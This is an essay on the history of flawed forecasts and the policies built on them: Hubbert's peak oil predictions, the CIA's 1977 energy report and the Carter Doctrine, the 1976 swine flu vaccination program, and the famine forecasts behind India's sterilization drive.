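Hubbert's own paper showed that a state's oil production could peak more than once. In Illinois, drillers found oil from about 1905 by studying rocks at the surface, and production then fell for 25 years. In 1937 they began using seismographs to look deeper, and production soon reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. A single bell curve drawn through the Illinois figures in 1930 would have missed most of the state's oil. Hubbert wrote that production could pass through "one or several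 maxima", and he expected a third round of discoveries in Illinois. But for the country as a whole he drew one hump, like the one in Ohio's production record. Ohio's production later rose again and passed its 1890s peak in 2019.

The more basic problem was that U could change. The amount of oil in the ground is fixed, but Hubbert's estimates covered only oil that companies could produce "by methods now in use", and that amount changes with the methods. Estimates of it had already changed a great deal by the time he wrote. His main source had put the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels a few years earlier, and Hubbert used 375 billion.

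Goldberg (2016), in *Article Review 64*, compares an oil company's proved reserves to the bread on a supermarket's shelves, which has to last only until the next delivery. In 1942, estimators thought California's Kern River field had 54 million barrels left. By 1982, it had produced a total of 736 million barrels and had an estimated 970 million left.

New technology changed the national total in the same way. From about 2008, companies combined horizontal drilling, which turns the well sideways to follow a layer of rock, with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid. This released oil from shale too dense for ordinary wells. High prices in the 2000s made the experiments worth paying for. American oil production more than doubled in a decade.

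Hubbert's upper limit would have been too low even without shale. Deming's figures imply that American wells produced roughly 40 billion barrels between 2009 and 2021. About 200 billion of the 239 billion total had therefore been produced by the end of 2008, when the country was still producing 1.8 billion a year.

Deming calls the predictions "grossly in error" and suspects that ideology influenced them. In the 1930s Hubbert helped found technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy instead of markets and prices. Whatever his reasons, his curve leaves out prices. Still, the verdict is too harsh for some uses of the forecast. Someone deciding in 1960 whether the country would need to import more oil could have relied on it for the rest of their career, but it would have misled someone who invested in 2005 on the assumption that American production could only fall.

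### The CIA's forecast of April 1977

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut production and banned exports to the United States because it supported Israel in that month's war. Prices quadrupled. The peak in U.S. oil production that Hubbert forecast had come three years earlier, and Americans waiting in line for gasoline found it easy to believe that he had predicted the shortage. When Carter took office in January 1977, the columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that the government was accepting Hubbert's thesis as the premise of its energy policy, and called this "very new".

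At a news conference on April 15, Carter said that the CIA had given him a report showing that the world's energy prospects were worse than people believed. He intended to use the report to build support for his energy plan. On April 18 he told a television audience that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil production could probably rise for only another six or eight years. The CIA released its report the same day, and Carter presented his plan to Congress on April 20.

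The CIA's *The International Energy Situation* (1977) estimated each region's demand for energy from its expected economic growth, then subtracted savings from higher prices and existing conservation measures. It also subtracted the energy that other fuels and other oil producers could supply. The rest would have to come from OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. The report projected that demand for OPEC's oil would reach 47 to 51 million barrels a day by 1985. To meet that demand, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 19 to 23 million barrels a day, but the report expected it to be able to produce 18 million at most.

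The analysts were gloomier than most forecasters partly because they expected Soviet oil production, then about 10 million barrels a day, to peak by the early 1980s and fall to between 8 and 10 million by 1985. They had noticed missed drilling targets, flooding in important fields and no reports of large discoveries. They predicted that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which together exported about 1 million barrels a day to the West, would instead need to import "a minimum of 3.5 million", and at worst 4.5 million.

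Marshall Goldman, a Harvard specialist on the Soviet economy, objected that Moscow could not pay for the oil imports, according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Assessment of CIA's Studies on the Prospects for Soviet Oil Production* (1977). He argued that they would cost $12 billion to $15 billion a year in Western currency, and that the Soviet Union earned 45 to 50 percent of its foreign exchange by selling oil. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency expected production to level off and forecast 12 to 13 million barrels a day in 1985. The staff nevertheless concluded that nobody had effectively challenged the CIA's production estimates.

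The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Soviet Oil Situation* (1978) rejects the New York Times's suspicion that the CIA had "cooked" the facts to suit the president. It traces the pessimistic estimate to the fall of 1976, before Carter took office. Two groups of CIA analysts had worked on the question separately, and both came to expect serious trouble. However, the committee's staff concluded that the release of the CIA's report was political, since Carter had said so himself.

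The investigators also consulted about two dozen oil experts, and nearly all doubted that the Soviet Union would become a net importer. The CIA's own analysts doubted it too, and one called the published sentence "a terrible glitch". They told the investigators that the Soviet bloc would need to import 3.5 to 4.5 million barrels if its economy kept growing and its energy policies stayed the same, but they expected Moscow to do almost anything to avoid importing so much.

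The analysts had made a projection and published it as a forecast. The committee's staff decided that readers should treat the figure as a worst case, but the CIA had printed 3.5 million barrels a day as the minimum. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, then repeated the range to a House subcommittee without stating the assumptions. In July 1977 the CIA published a better version, in which modest conservation would cut Soviet oil use in 1985 from 10.1 to 9.4 million barrels a day. If production was near the top of the CIA's range, the Soviet Union would need no imports for its own use.

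Soviet production in 1985 was about 11.9 million barrels a day, just below the DIA's range, and the country was still exporting oil. The CIA was much further off about OPEC, which produced about 16 million barrels a day that year, less than half the demand the CIA had expected. The CIA's error about Soviet oil could explain at most 5.5 million barrels a day of the difference. The rest arose mainly because consumers used less oil after prices jumped again in 1979 and producers outside OPEC pumped more. The CIA had made its forecast conditional on no great increase in conservation and had predicted that prices would rise to ration supplies, but it greatly underestimated how much buyers and producers would respond.

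A more accurate CIA report would probably not have changed Carter's plan, which his staff was already preparing, though he would have lost a talking point. The general belief in depletion had more influence than the report. Vincent McKelvey, the director of the US Geological Survey, thought that human ingenuity would keep expanding the supply of usable resources, and the administration pressed him to resign. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* adds that officials cited Hubbert's forecasts to deny subsidies for oil exploration, reasoning that there was no point in paying companies to look for oil that did not exist.

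### Stockpiles, car standards and synthetic fuel

Some energy policies of the 1970s did not depend on depletion forecasts. In 1975 Congress responded to the embargo and the price rise that came with it by creating the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stockpile of crude oil, and setting fuel economy standards for new cars. A sudden interruption in supply can hurt a country that imports oil however much oil remains in the ground, so Congress would have had good reason to pass these measures even without Hubbert's forecasts.

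Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in the Energy Security Act of 1980, after the Iranian revolution had cut Iran's oil production and raised prices again. Its purpose was to help companies make liquid and gaseous fuels from coal, oil shale and tar sands. The act set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It provided for about $20 billion at first, and up to $68 billion more if Congress later approved a fuller strategy.

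A price shock led to the law, but to justify a plant that would run for thirty years, investors also had to believe that oil prices would stay high. Depletion forecasts gave them a reason to believe it. Suppose a plant makes 50,000 barrels a day at a cost of $60 each. It earns $365 million a year if oil sells for $80 and loses about $550 million a year if oil falls to $30.

Oil prices fell through the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. The corporation never came close to its targets, and Congress closed it that year. It had committed only a small part of its money, to a handful of projects. Because Congress had divided the funding into stages, taxpayers avoided most of the possible loss. But about 2,000 people in western Colorado lost their jobs when Exxon abandoned the Colony oil shale project there in May 1982.

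### Did scarcity forecasts send the US military to the Gulf?

Stern (2012), in *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy, 1909-1980*, argues that mistaken forecasts did far more damage abroad than at home. In 1909 a government geologist estimated that American oil might run out by 1935. Similar forecasts followed around both world wars, and each time officials concluded that the country had to secure foreign oil before a rival did. They didn't reconsider when the predicted shortages failed to occur. Stern calls this a ratchet, because policy in the Middle East could become more aggressive but not less.

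The last step in the ratchet Stern describes is the Carter Doctrine of January 1980, which warned that the United States would use military force to protect its interests in the Persian Gulf. He traces it to the CIA's 1977 forecast that Soviet oil would soon run short, which raised the possibility that the Soviet Union might seize Iran's. In August 1977 a strategic review for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, identified the Gulf as a likely place for conflict with Moscow. Carter then approved plans for a force that could deploy there quickly. The DIA and government geologists disputed the CIA's view of Soviet oil, but Stern found no evidence that the council's staff ever weighed their objections. *The Experts' Apocalypse* also counts American support for Iraq in the 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War among the policies based on belief in oil scarcity.

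Stern has strong evidence that officials expected scarcity, but it is harder to show that they would have acted differently if they had expected plenty. The embargo and the price rise of 1973–74 had already convinced Washington that events in the Gulf could hurt the American economy. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger threatened to seize Saudi oil fields over the embargo, a dispute about current deliveries. Stern, following the economist M. A. Adelman, argues that the embargo itself barely worked, because oil is sold in one world market and the United States could buy from other sellers. He blames the gasoline lines on American price controls. But Adelman also acknowledged that the producers' cuts raised the price for everyone, which is a reason to care about the Gulf whether or not oil is running out.

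Timing also counts against the forecast as the main cause. The CIA published it in April 1977. Carter announced his doctrine almost three years later, after the shah of Iran had fallen, Iran's oil production had dropped by about half, and militants had taken the staff of the American embassy hostage. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan less than a month before the speech. In an earlier memo, a council analyst urged the United States to fight for Iran's oil province even at the risk of nuclear war. As Stern quotes the memo, the analyst argued mainly that Europe and Japan would fall under Soviet domination without Gulf oil, which requires only that the allies depended on the Gulf and does not rely on the forecast.

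Turner still believed in 1980 that Soviet oil production would collapse, but he didn't think a shortage would drive the Soviets into Iran. The forecast probably helped make the Gulf a priority for military planners in 1977, but the events of 1979 would probably still have produced a warning much like Carter's if the council had adopted the DIA's forecast instead.

The 1953 coup in Iran, which the United States and Britain organized after Iran nationalized its oil industry, fits the theory less well. Stern acknowledges that oil was abundant at the time, that Britain wanted its lost oil revenue back, and that Washington feared communism. He doubts that Washington would have taken such an extreme step without anxiety about oil, but this is a guess. The historical survey *Oil and American Insecurity* (2021) describes a broader motive for American oil diplomacy after 1945, which was to protect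 first the domestic economy and then the world economy.

Goldberg reviewed a later version of Stern's argument and found it convincing overall, but questioned whether the panic after the First World War was ideological. Under American law at the time, each landowner could keep whatever oil came up through his well, so neighbors raced to pump and ruined the pressure in shared fields. Wells ran dry with most of the oil still underground. Observers who didn't yet understand this had reason to think the country was running out of oil.

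### The second wave

In 1998, when oil was cheap, the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère published *The End of Cheap Oil* in Scientific American. They used a Hubbert-style curve to predict that world production would peak soon after 2000 and then decline irreversibly. The prediction gained a large audience as prices climbed, passing $140 a barrel in the summer of 2008.

In a 2005 report for the US Department of Energy, Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling collected other people's predictions of the peak in oil production, which disagreed widely, and estimated how long it would take to prepare. Preparation would be slow because cars stay on the road for many years and synthetic fuel plants take years to build. They concluded that a crash program begun 20 years before the peak could prevent a shortage of liquid fuel. Starting 10 years ahead would leave a shortage lasting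 about a decade, and waiting for the peak would leave one lasting more than two decades. On these estimates, the government had to start at once if the peak might come by 2025.

This is the cost-loss rule with a long lead time, and the reasoning is sound, but the report's list of remedies was incomplete. It covered heavy oil, fuel from coal and gas, better recovery from old fields and more efficient vehicles, but not shale oil, which drillers would soon produce in large quantities. The report also cited North American natural gas as a warning against trusting optimistic resource estimates, shortly before shale drilling produced a gas glut.

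The government never began the crash program. If it had, the new plants would have been running when the oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, largely because of shale. Doing nothing turned out to be cheaper, though nobody could have known this in 2005.

In 2007 Congress required 36 billion gallons of biofuel a year by 2022. Gasoline was expensive, President George W. Bush wanted to reduce oil imports, farm states wanted a bigger market for corn, and some supporters hoped to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Predictions of a peak in oil production had little to do with the decision. Congress also forecast that 16 billion of those gallons would come from grasses, wood and crop waste. Producers never reached even 1 billion gallons from these sources, and regulators waived most of that requirement.

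Defenders of Campbell and Laherrère point out that production of conventional crude, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, has hardly grown since the mid-2000s. That is a fair defense of their geology, but governments were worried about the total supply of oil, whatever its source.

### Waste and payoff

Deming believes that the false fear of scarcity led governments to waste money on alternatives when they should have encouraged oil production. The synthetic fuels program is good evidence for this, and so is the decision to withhold exploration subsidies, if the subsidies would have paid off. But Deming gives no estimate of the total cost and admits it is hard to quantify. He also blames the forecasts for conservation measures, many of which had other causes and some of which saved money.

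The evidence on conservation is better than the evidence on new fuels. In 2001 the National Research Council estimated that about $7 billion of federal research on energy efficiency since 1978 had returned about $30 billion, mostly through better refrigerators, lighting and windows. The following year it estimated that Americans would be using about 2.8 million more barrels of oil a day if their vehicles had not become more efficient since the 1970s. Those gains came partly from fuel economy standards and partly from high gasoline prices. Presidents sold oil from the strategic reserve during the 1991 Gulf War and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when war rather than depletion threatened supplies.

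A refrigerator that uses half as much electricity saves its owner money at almost any energy price, and an oil stockpile is useful in any supply interruption. But a plant that turns coal into gasoline makes money only if oil stays expensive. Officials in 1980 couldn't have known that the forecasts were wrong, but they could have asked which programs would be worth having either way.

Research into new sources of oil and gas was a gamble, and one of the gambles succeeded. In the late 1970s, when officials thought natural gas was running out too, the Department of Energy began to fund studies of gas trapped in the shales of the eastern United States, including early work on fracturing and directional drilling. Private companies did most of the later development and took most of the risk. But fear of scarcity led the government to fund some of the research behind the shale boom, so the depletion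 forecasts were, to a small extent, self-defeating.

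## The 1976 swine flu warning and the US vaccination program

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the United States against swine flu, which had so far killed one soldier. His health officials believed they had only two weeks to decide, because manufacturers needed a huge supply of fertilized eggs to grow the vaccine. By mid-December the program had vaccinated over 40 million people, but the pandemic had not come, and some of those vaccinated had developed a paralyzing illness.

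### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to reconstruct what had happened. According to their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, began falling ill in January 1976. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the flu cases were the Victoria strain, which was common that winter, but the state laboratory could not identify the virus in some samples. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, reported that four men, including the one who died, had swine flu.

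Investigators eventually found 13 cases and estimated from blood tests that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. It had clearly passed from person to person, which nobody had seen on this scale since the 1920s. But investigators found no such spread anywhere else, including in the surrounding towns, at other Army camps or abroad.

Influenza specialists had several reasons to worry. People under 50 probably had no antibodies to the virus. Its surface proteins differed sharply from those of the strains then circulating, and the last two such changes, in 1957 and 1968, had both led to pandemics. It also resembled the virus thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including 500,000 in the United States.

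Many specialists were already expecting a pandemic. On February 13 the New York Times published an article by the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who observed that pandemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Two intervals are very little evidence for a cycle, and this cycle would have put the next pandemic in 1979. According to another theory, flu viruses had a limited number of forms, which returned once enough people without immunity had been born. Two researchers had used this theory in 1973 to predict a swine-like virus between about 1985 and 1991. Neither theory predicted a pandemic in 1976, but both made the Fort Dix virus look like an expected pandemic virus that had arrived early. An older strain returned and spread around the world in 1977, but the next pandemic from a new strain came in 2009.

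### How a small chance became a "strong possibility"

On March 10 the CDC's outside advisers on immunization met to discuss the outbreak. Kilbourne, who attended as a guest, thought a pandemic was very likely. Most of the others put the chance between 2 and 20 percent but didn't tell one another their estimates. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it. The table traces the forecast from that meeting to Congress.

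| 1976 | Who | How they described the chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most advisers, privately | 2 to 20 percent |
| March 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memorandum | "a strong possibility" |
| March 15 | James Dickson, a senior health official, to Health Secretary David Mathews | "Unknown" |
| March 15 | Mathews, to the White House budget director | "there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall" |
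| March 24 | Ford, to the press | "a very real possibility" |
| Spring | Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, to Congress | "a good likelihood" |

The officials also failed to separate the question of whether the virus would spread from the question of how deadly it would be if it did. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, and one pandemic in ten would be as deadly as 1918, the chance of another 1918 would be 1 percent. Few of the advisers expected anything that severe, partly because by 1976 antibiotics could treat the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. But Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans, which was twice the 1918 death toll for a population twice as large.

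Sencer's memorandum helped create this impression. The second fact it listed was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the program under him, maintain that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic in its presentation and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. Their account is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, though Sencer never predicted a repeat of 1918.

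The memorandum called the situation "go or no go" and offered four options, including doing nothing. Sencer recommended that the government buy vaccine for everyone and that state health departments and private doctors give it between September and November. Only the decision to make vaccine was urgent, because manufacturers needed eggs, but Sencer combined it with the decision to vaccinate in one proposal with one deadline.

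Doctors in 1976 seldom stated odds. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's report, explains that the doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on judgments they couldn't call scientific, especially in front of laymen. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give Mathews or Ford a figure.

A numerical estimate of the chance of a pandemic would probably not have stopped the government from acting. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that if a pandemic came, no politician could tell voters he had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent. One of Ford's aides thought it was impossible to reject the memorandum because somebody would leak it. But an estimate might have changed what the government did, because the case for making a vaccine was much stronger than the case for giving it to people immediately.

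### Making the vaccine and injecting it

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), in an economic study of the program, estimated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They assumed that the vaccine would cost 50 cents per person to buy and 50 cents to give, or $200 million for 200 million people. If vaccination prevented only half of the loss, because no vaccine works perfectly and some people would refuse it, it would still save $3 billion.

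By the cost-loss rule, making the vaccine and injecting everyone pays for itself when the chance of an epidemic is above 6.7 percent ($200 million divided by $3 billion). A cheaper plan is to make the vaccine but inject people only if the virus comes back. If the injections would still be in time, that plan pays for itself above about 3.4 percent. The table shows the average gain or loss from each plan.

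| Chance of an epidemic | Make vaccine, inject only if the virus returns | Make vaccine and inject everyone now | Waiting is better unless delay would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | –$42 million | –$140 million | $4.9 billion |
| 10% | +$190 million | +$100 million | $900 million |
| 20% | +$480 million | +$400 million | $400 million |

Neither plan is worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic is 2 percent, but making the vaccine is clearly worthwhile at 10 or 20 percent. An adviser who put the chance at 2 percent should therefore have disagreed with one who put it at 20, but both could endorse the same recommendation because neither gave a number.

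Whether to vaccinate immediately depends on the last column. If the chance of an epidemic is 10 percent, waiting saves an average of $90 million on unneeded injections, but vaccination starts late if an epidemic comes. Waiting is still the better plan unless the delay would add more than $900 million to the cost of the epidemic, nearly a third of what prompt vaccination would save. If the chance is 20 percent, that threshold is much lower.

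These calculations leave out harm from the vaccine. A pandemic like that of 1918 would have cost far more than $6 billion, and if the loss were ten times as large, even a 2 percent chance would justify vaccinating everyone. But a pandemic that severe was much less likely than an ordinary one.

Schoenbaum and his co-authors asked experts to estimate the chance of an epidemic and used 10 percent in their analysis. They found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit, but that a program for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59 percent of them accepted the vaccine. The study appeared on September 30, the day before vaccination began. The program reached a little over 40 million people. Even if all of them had been 25 or over, that would have been about a third of the age group.

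### Alexander's question

At the March 10 meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked at what point in the preparations and the course of the disease the government should stop preparing to immunize everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A New York Times reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question, and several members later remembered only that Alexander had said something about stockpiling.

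Alexander argued on medical grounds that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. The government could throw away unused vaccine but could not reverse an injection. He also thought people would cooperate better if they could see the danger. He said that if swine flu broke out in Denver, health workers could immunize Seattle because everyone would move fast.

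The CDC objected to stockpiling the vaccine because flu might spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. Vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, and air travelers could carry the virus across the country in that time. A staff study in the spring estimated that a vaccination campaign starting from a stockpile would take at least 9 to 11 weeks. In 1957 and 1968, flu had reached a third of the states 10 and 12 weeks, respectively, after laboratories first isolated the new virus. To stay ahead of a similar spread, health workers would have to finish within 8 to 10 weeks, and the study concluded that only some states could do so. The objection was entirely about time, since keeping the vaccine for a year would cost only $7 million to $8 million.

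The study's figures make waiting look less hopeless than the study concluded. The earlier epidemics peaked after 14 and 15 weeks. If vaccination took 9 to 11 weeks, the last people vaccinated would be immune after 11 to 13 weeks, just before the peak. Many people would have caught flu by then, but many others would have been protected. The study also assumed that clinics would close on Sundays even in an emergency. But its estimates were minimums, and they depended on doctors spotting the second outbreak quickly. At a 10 percent chance of an epidemic, the choice was probably close.

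The case for mass vaccination weakened as the months passed. By late June nobody had found another outbreak, even in the Southern Hemisphere, where winter had begun. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, now wanted to stockpile the vaccine and train local volunteers who could immunize a whole neighborhood in a day or two. Tests had also shown that a single dose could not protect children well without making many of them ill, so the program could not yet protect the people most likely to spread flu. The advisers still voted to continue. State officials said their plans were too far along to change.

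The estimated risk of a pandemic should have fallen between March and July 1976, but officials had never given President Ford a numerical probability that they could lower. In July he still heard, as he had in March, that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

### Why the World Health Organization waited

The World Health Organization (WHO) gave its members different advice on the same evidence. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) shows that the WHO was initially no more skeptical than the CDC. Three WHO observers attended the March 10 meeting, and one said it was probably safest to go ahead with a vaccine. After Ford's announcement, an unnamed WHO official said the organization was "surprised" by the American plan. American officials applied pressure, and the WHO endorsed the plan the next day.

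On April 7 and 8, flu experts from more than a dozen countries met in Geneva to advise the WHO, which then recommended that countries wait and see. Some scientific evidence supported waiting. Nobody had found the virus outside Fort Dix, and it had stopped spreading there without intervention. British researchers had infected six volunteers with it, and only one became even moderately ill. That experiment was weak evidence because the researchers had grown the virus in eggs, which tends to weaken it. Kilbourne called the conclusion "nonsense".

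Most countries also had no practical way to copy the American program. Britain's main manufacturer made just over a million doses of flu vaccine a year and might have managed three million in an emergency. Countries without vaccine factories had even fewer options. Some experts hoped to use cheaper vaccines made from live, weakened virus, but others feared that governments would use them before they were safe.

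The WHO was right about the virus, but its advice to wait would have been dangerous if a pandemic had come. Dehner argues that waiting depended on a patchy system for detecting new outbreaks, and that vaccine would have arrived too late, as it had in 1957 and 1968. Alexander wanted to make the vaccine first and wait only to inject it, whereas the WHO was waiting to make it as well. The United States could have followed Alexander's plan, since it had most of the world's capacity to make flu vaccine.

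### What the program did

Congress approved the $135 million in April, but vaccination did not start until October 1. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits over the vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to bottle it without protection. In August, Congress agreed to make the federal government the defendant in such suits. It acted just after a deadly pneumonia struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Many had feared it was swine flu, but it was a new illness, Legionnaires' disease.

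Sencer and Millar report that the program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, more than any previous flu campaign. Sencer's budget left out the program's effects on other public health work. Manufacturers had stopped making Victoria vaccine to concentrate on swine flu, although Victoria flu had killed over 12,000 Americans the winter before. In December a CDC official announced that measles cases had risen 64 percent in a year and blamed the swine flu program for taking resources from other work.

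In late November a Minnesota health official told the CDC about a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. By December 14 the agency knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people who had been vaccinated during the previous month. The government suspended the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination. Califano removed Sencer as director of the CDC the following February.

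The CDC's advisers estimated in January 1977 that the vaccine caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, and later studies put the figure at about one in 100,000. Among 40 million people, these rates would mean roughly 200 to 400 cases. *Reflections* gives the risk of death as about one in two million, which would mean about 20 deaths.

This risk was small compared with the danger of a pandemic. The CDC counted over 33,000 American deaths from the pandemic of 1968–69. If vaccinating 200 million people prevented half as many deaths in a similar pandemic, it would save about 16,500 lives and cause about 100 deaths. Counting only deaths, vaccination was justified if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.6 percent. The chance may well have been higher than that in March, but nobody worked out whether it still was in October or December. The consent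 forms given to the people who became paralyzed did not warn them about the syndrome.

Later evidence suggests that the virus was never likely to cause a major epidemic. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, cites an estimate that each infected person would have infected only 1.1 to 1.2 others. An outbreak grows slowly when that number is just above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Richard Krause, who directed the federal institute for infectious disease research in 1976 and supported the program, writes that nobody had this calculation at the time and concedes that "we may have acted too soon".

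### Seven failings and a defense

Neustadt and Fineberg rejected the common belief that Ford had acted to help his election campaign. They found seven other faults in how officials made the decision:

- Specialists trusted theories that rested on very little evidence.
- Some of the participants already had personal causes that the program would serve, such as raising the standing of preventive medicine.
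- Health officials were too eager to make their political superiors do what the officials thought right.
- The government committed itself early to more than it needed to decide.
- Nobody set out the uncertainties in a way that would help officials reconsider later.
- Nobody questioned the scientific reasoning, or the practical difficulties, closely enough.
- Officials gave too little thought to the press and to the long-term reputation of agencies such as the CDC.

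A reasonable precaution became a failure mainly because the government committed too early and left itself no way to reconsider. *Reflections* suggests that Sencer could have recommended making the vaccine and named a trigger for giving it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was like buying insurance, and that the government had not separated the decision to make it from the decision to immunize everyone.

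Sencer and Millar replied in 2006, when governments were preparing for a possible bird flu pandemic. They argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. By their account, the program cost $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 prices, while a pandemic could have cost far more. They added that if swine flu had been spreading, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré.

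This is a strong defense of making the vaccine but a weaker one of injecting it in October, because the virus was not spreading. Sencer and Millar list as one of their lessons that rare side effects appear only after a great many people have received a vaccine, which was a good reason to follow Alexander's advice and hold the vaccine until people needed it. They accept that the decision to start immunizing is open to "serious question and debate", and that Ford's personal involvement made the program look political and made it harder to stop.

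### The response in 2009

In April 2009 American laboratories identified a new H1N1 flu virus that was already spreading in Mexico and the United States. The US government ordered vaccine that spring but postponed the decision to use it while researchers ran trials and watched the Southern Hemisphere's flu season. When vaccine was scarce, doctors prioritized groups such as pregnant women, young people and health workers. A 2005 law already protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. CDC scientists held frequent press briefings.

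Officials also presented their worst case more carefully than in 1976. In August 2009 the president's science advisers described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and said it was a possibility for planners to consider rather than a prediction. The CDC later estimated that about 12,500 Americans had died. Around 80 million Americans were vaccinated, and researchers found only one or two extra cases of Guillain-Barré per million people vaccinated.

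But the first doses reached clinics in early October 2009, and the epidemic peaked later that month, before most people could get one. Sencer had feared this kind of delay, but it came mainly from the months manufacturers needed to grow the vaccine. Under Alexander's plan, they would have grown it before a second outbreak, leaving only the weeks needed to inject it.

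## Famine forecasts, population control and India's sterilization drive

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1977 Indian doctors performed more than ten million sterilizations, many of them on people whom officials had pressured or forced. The campaign for population control rested on three separate claims: that the world would soon have far more people, that food would run out, and that governments were therefore justified in using force to limit births. The famine prediction alone therefore does not explain the operations. Demographers' population forecasts were nearly right, but the famine forecasts were badly wrong. The case for force would have been weak even if the famine had come, because a forecast alone could not justify it.

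### People and food

In 1958 the United Nations projected that world population would reach 6.28 billion in 2000, more than double its size at the time. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compares this with the UN's later estimate of 6.06 billion and puts the error at 3.6 percent. The UN's worst projection for 2000, made in 1968, was 7 percent too high. The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 to about 6.15 billion, which reduces the 1958 projection's error to about 2 percent.

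World population is fairly easy to forecast a few decades ahead because most people alive now will still be alive then and errors for individual countries partly cancel out. Projections for single countries were off by an average of 17 percent over 30 years. Those for the largest countries, such as India, were much better, off by an average of 4 percent over 20 years.

The famine forecasts also assumed that farm output would grow too slowly. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, argued that by 1975 hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare. They concluded that better seeds, fertilizer and irrigation would all come too slowly. They wanted the United States to give food only to countries it could save, and they did not think India was one of them. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich praised their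 plan and declared that the battle to feed humanity was lost.

Famines occurred in the 1970s in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, the Sahel, Cambodia and elsewhere. Estimated deaths total a few million, and war or government policy caused or worsened several of these famines. Nobody kept a complete count, but deaths on the scale Ehrlich predicted would have shown up in the world's death rate. In a world of 4 billion people, 200 million starvation deaths over ten years would have added 5 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The death rate instead fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*.

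The Paddocks and Ehrlich wrote just after India's monsoon had failed two years in a row, and they underestimated how much farmers could grow with new seed in a normal year. Indian farmers harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and 29 million in 1976. New varieties and more fertilizer raised yields per hectare by about half, and farmers planted wheat on more land. Worldwide, cereal yields roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1990.

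India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed from Mexico in 1966, before either book appeared, so the famine forecasts in these books were not self-defeating. But an older, vaguer fear of hunger was one reason American foundations had paid for the plant breeding.

### The price of a prevented birth

A finance minister choosing between funding clinics and factories needed an estimate of the economic benefit of slower population growth. In 1958 the demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover published projections of India's population and economy from 1956 to 1986. The table compares two of their cases with rough actual figures. Their measure of income counts a child as less than a full consumer, so the last column is only approximately comparable.

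| | Birth rates stay the same | Birth rates fall by half by 1981 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1986 | 775 million | 590 million | about 770 million |
| Rise in income per consumer since 1956 | 38% | 95% | about 50% per person |

In their model, families with more children save less, and the government must spend more of the country's savings on schools and housing. That leaves less for factories, dams and farms, and the economy grows more slowly. In a simplified version, a country that invests a share s of its income, and needs k rupees of capital to produce one more rupee a year, has income per person growing at about

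s/k − n,

where n is the growth rate of the population. If the country invests 9 percent of its income and k is 3, total income grows at 3 percent a year. With population growth of 2.5 percent, income per person grows at 0.5 percent. If population growth falls to 1.5 percent, income per person grows three times as fast.

The formula leaves out labor, so an additional person consumes but adds nothing to output, and slower population growth must make everyone else richer. This assumption is reasonable for the first 15 years, because young children don't work, but harder to defend after that. Most of Coale and Hoover's result comes from dividing income among fewer people. If total income were the same in both cases, sharing it among 590 million people instead of 775 million would raise income per person by 31 percent.

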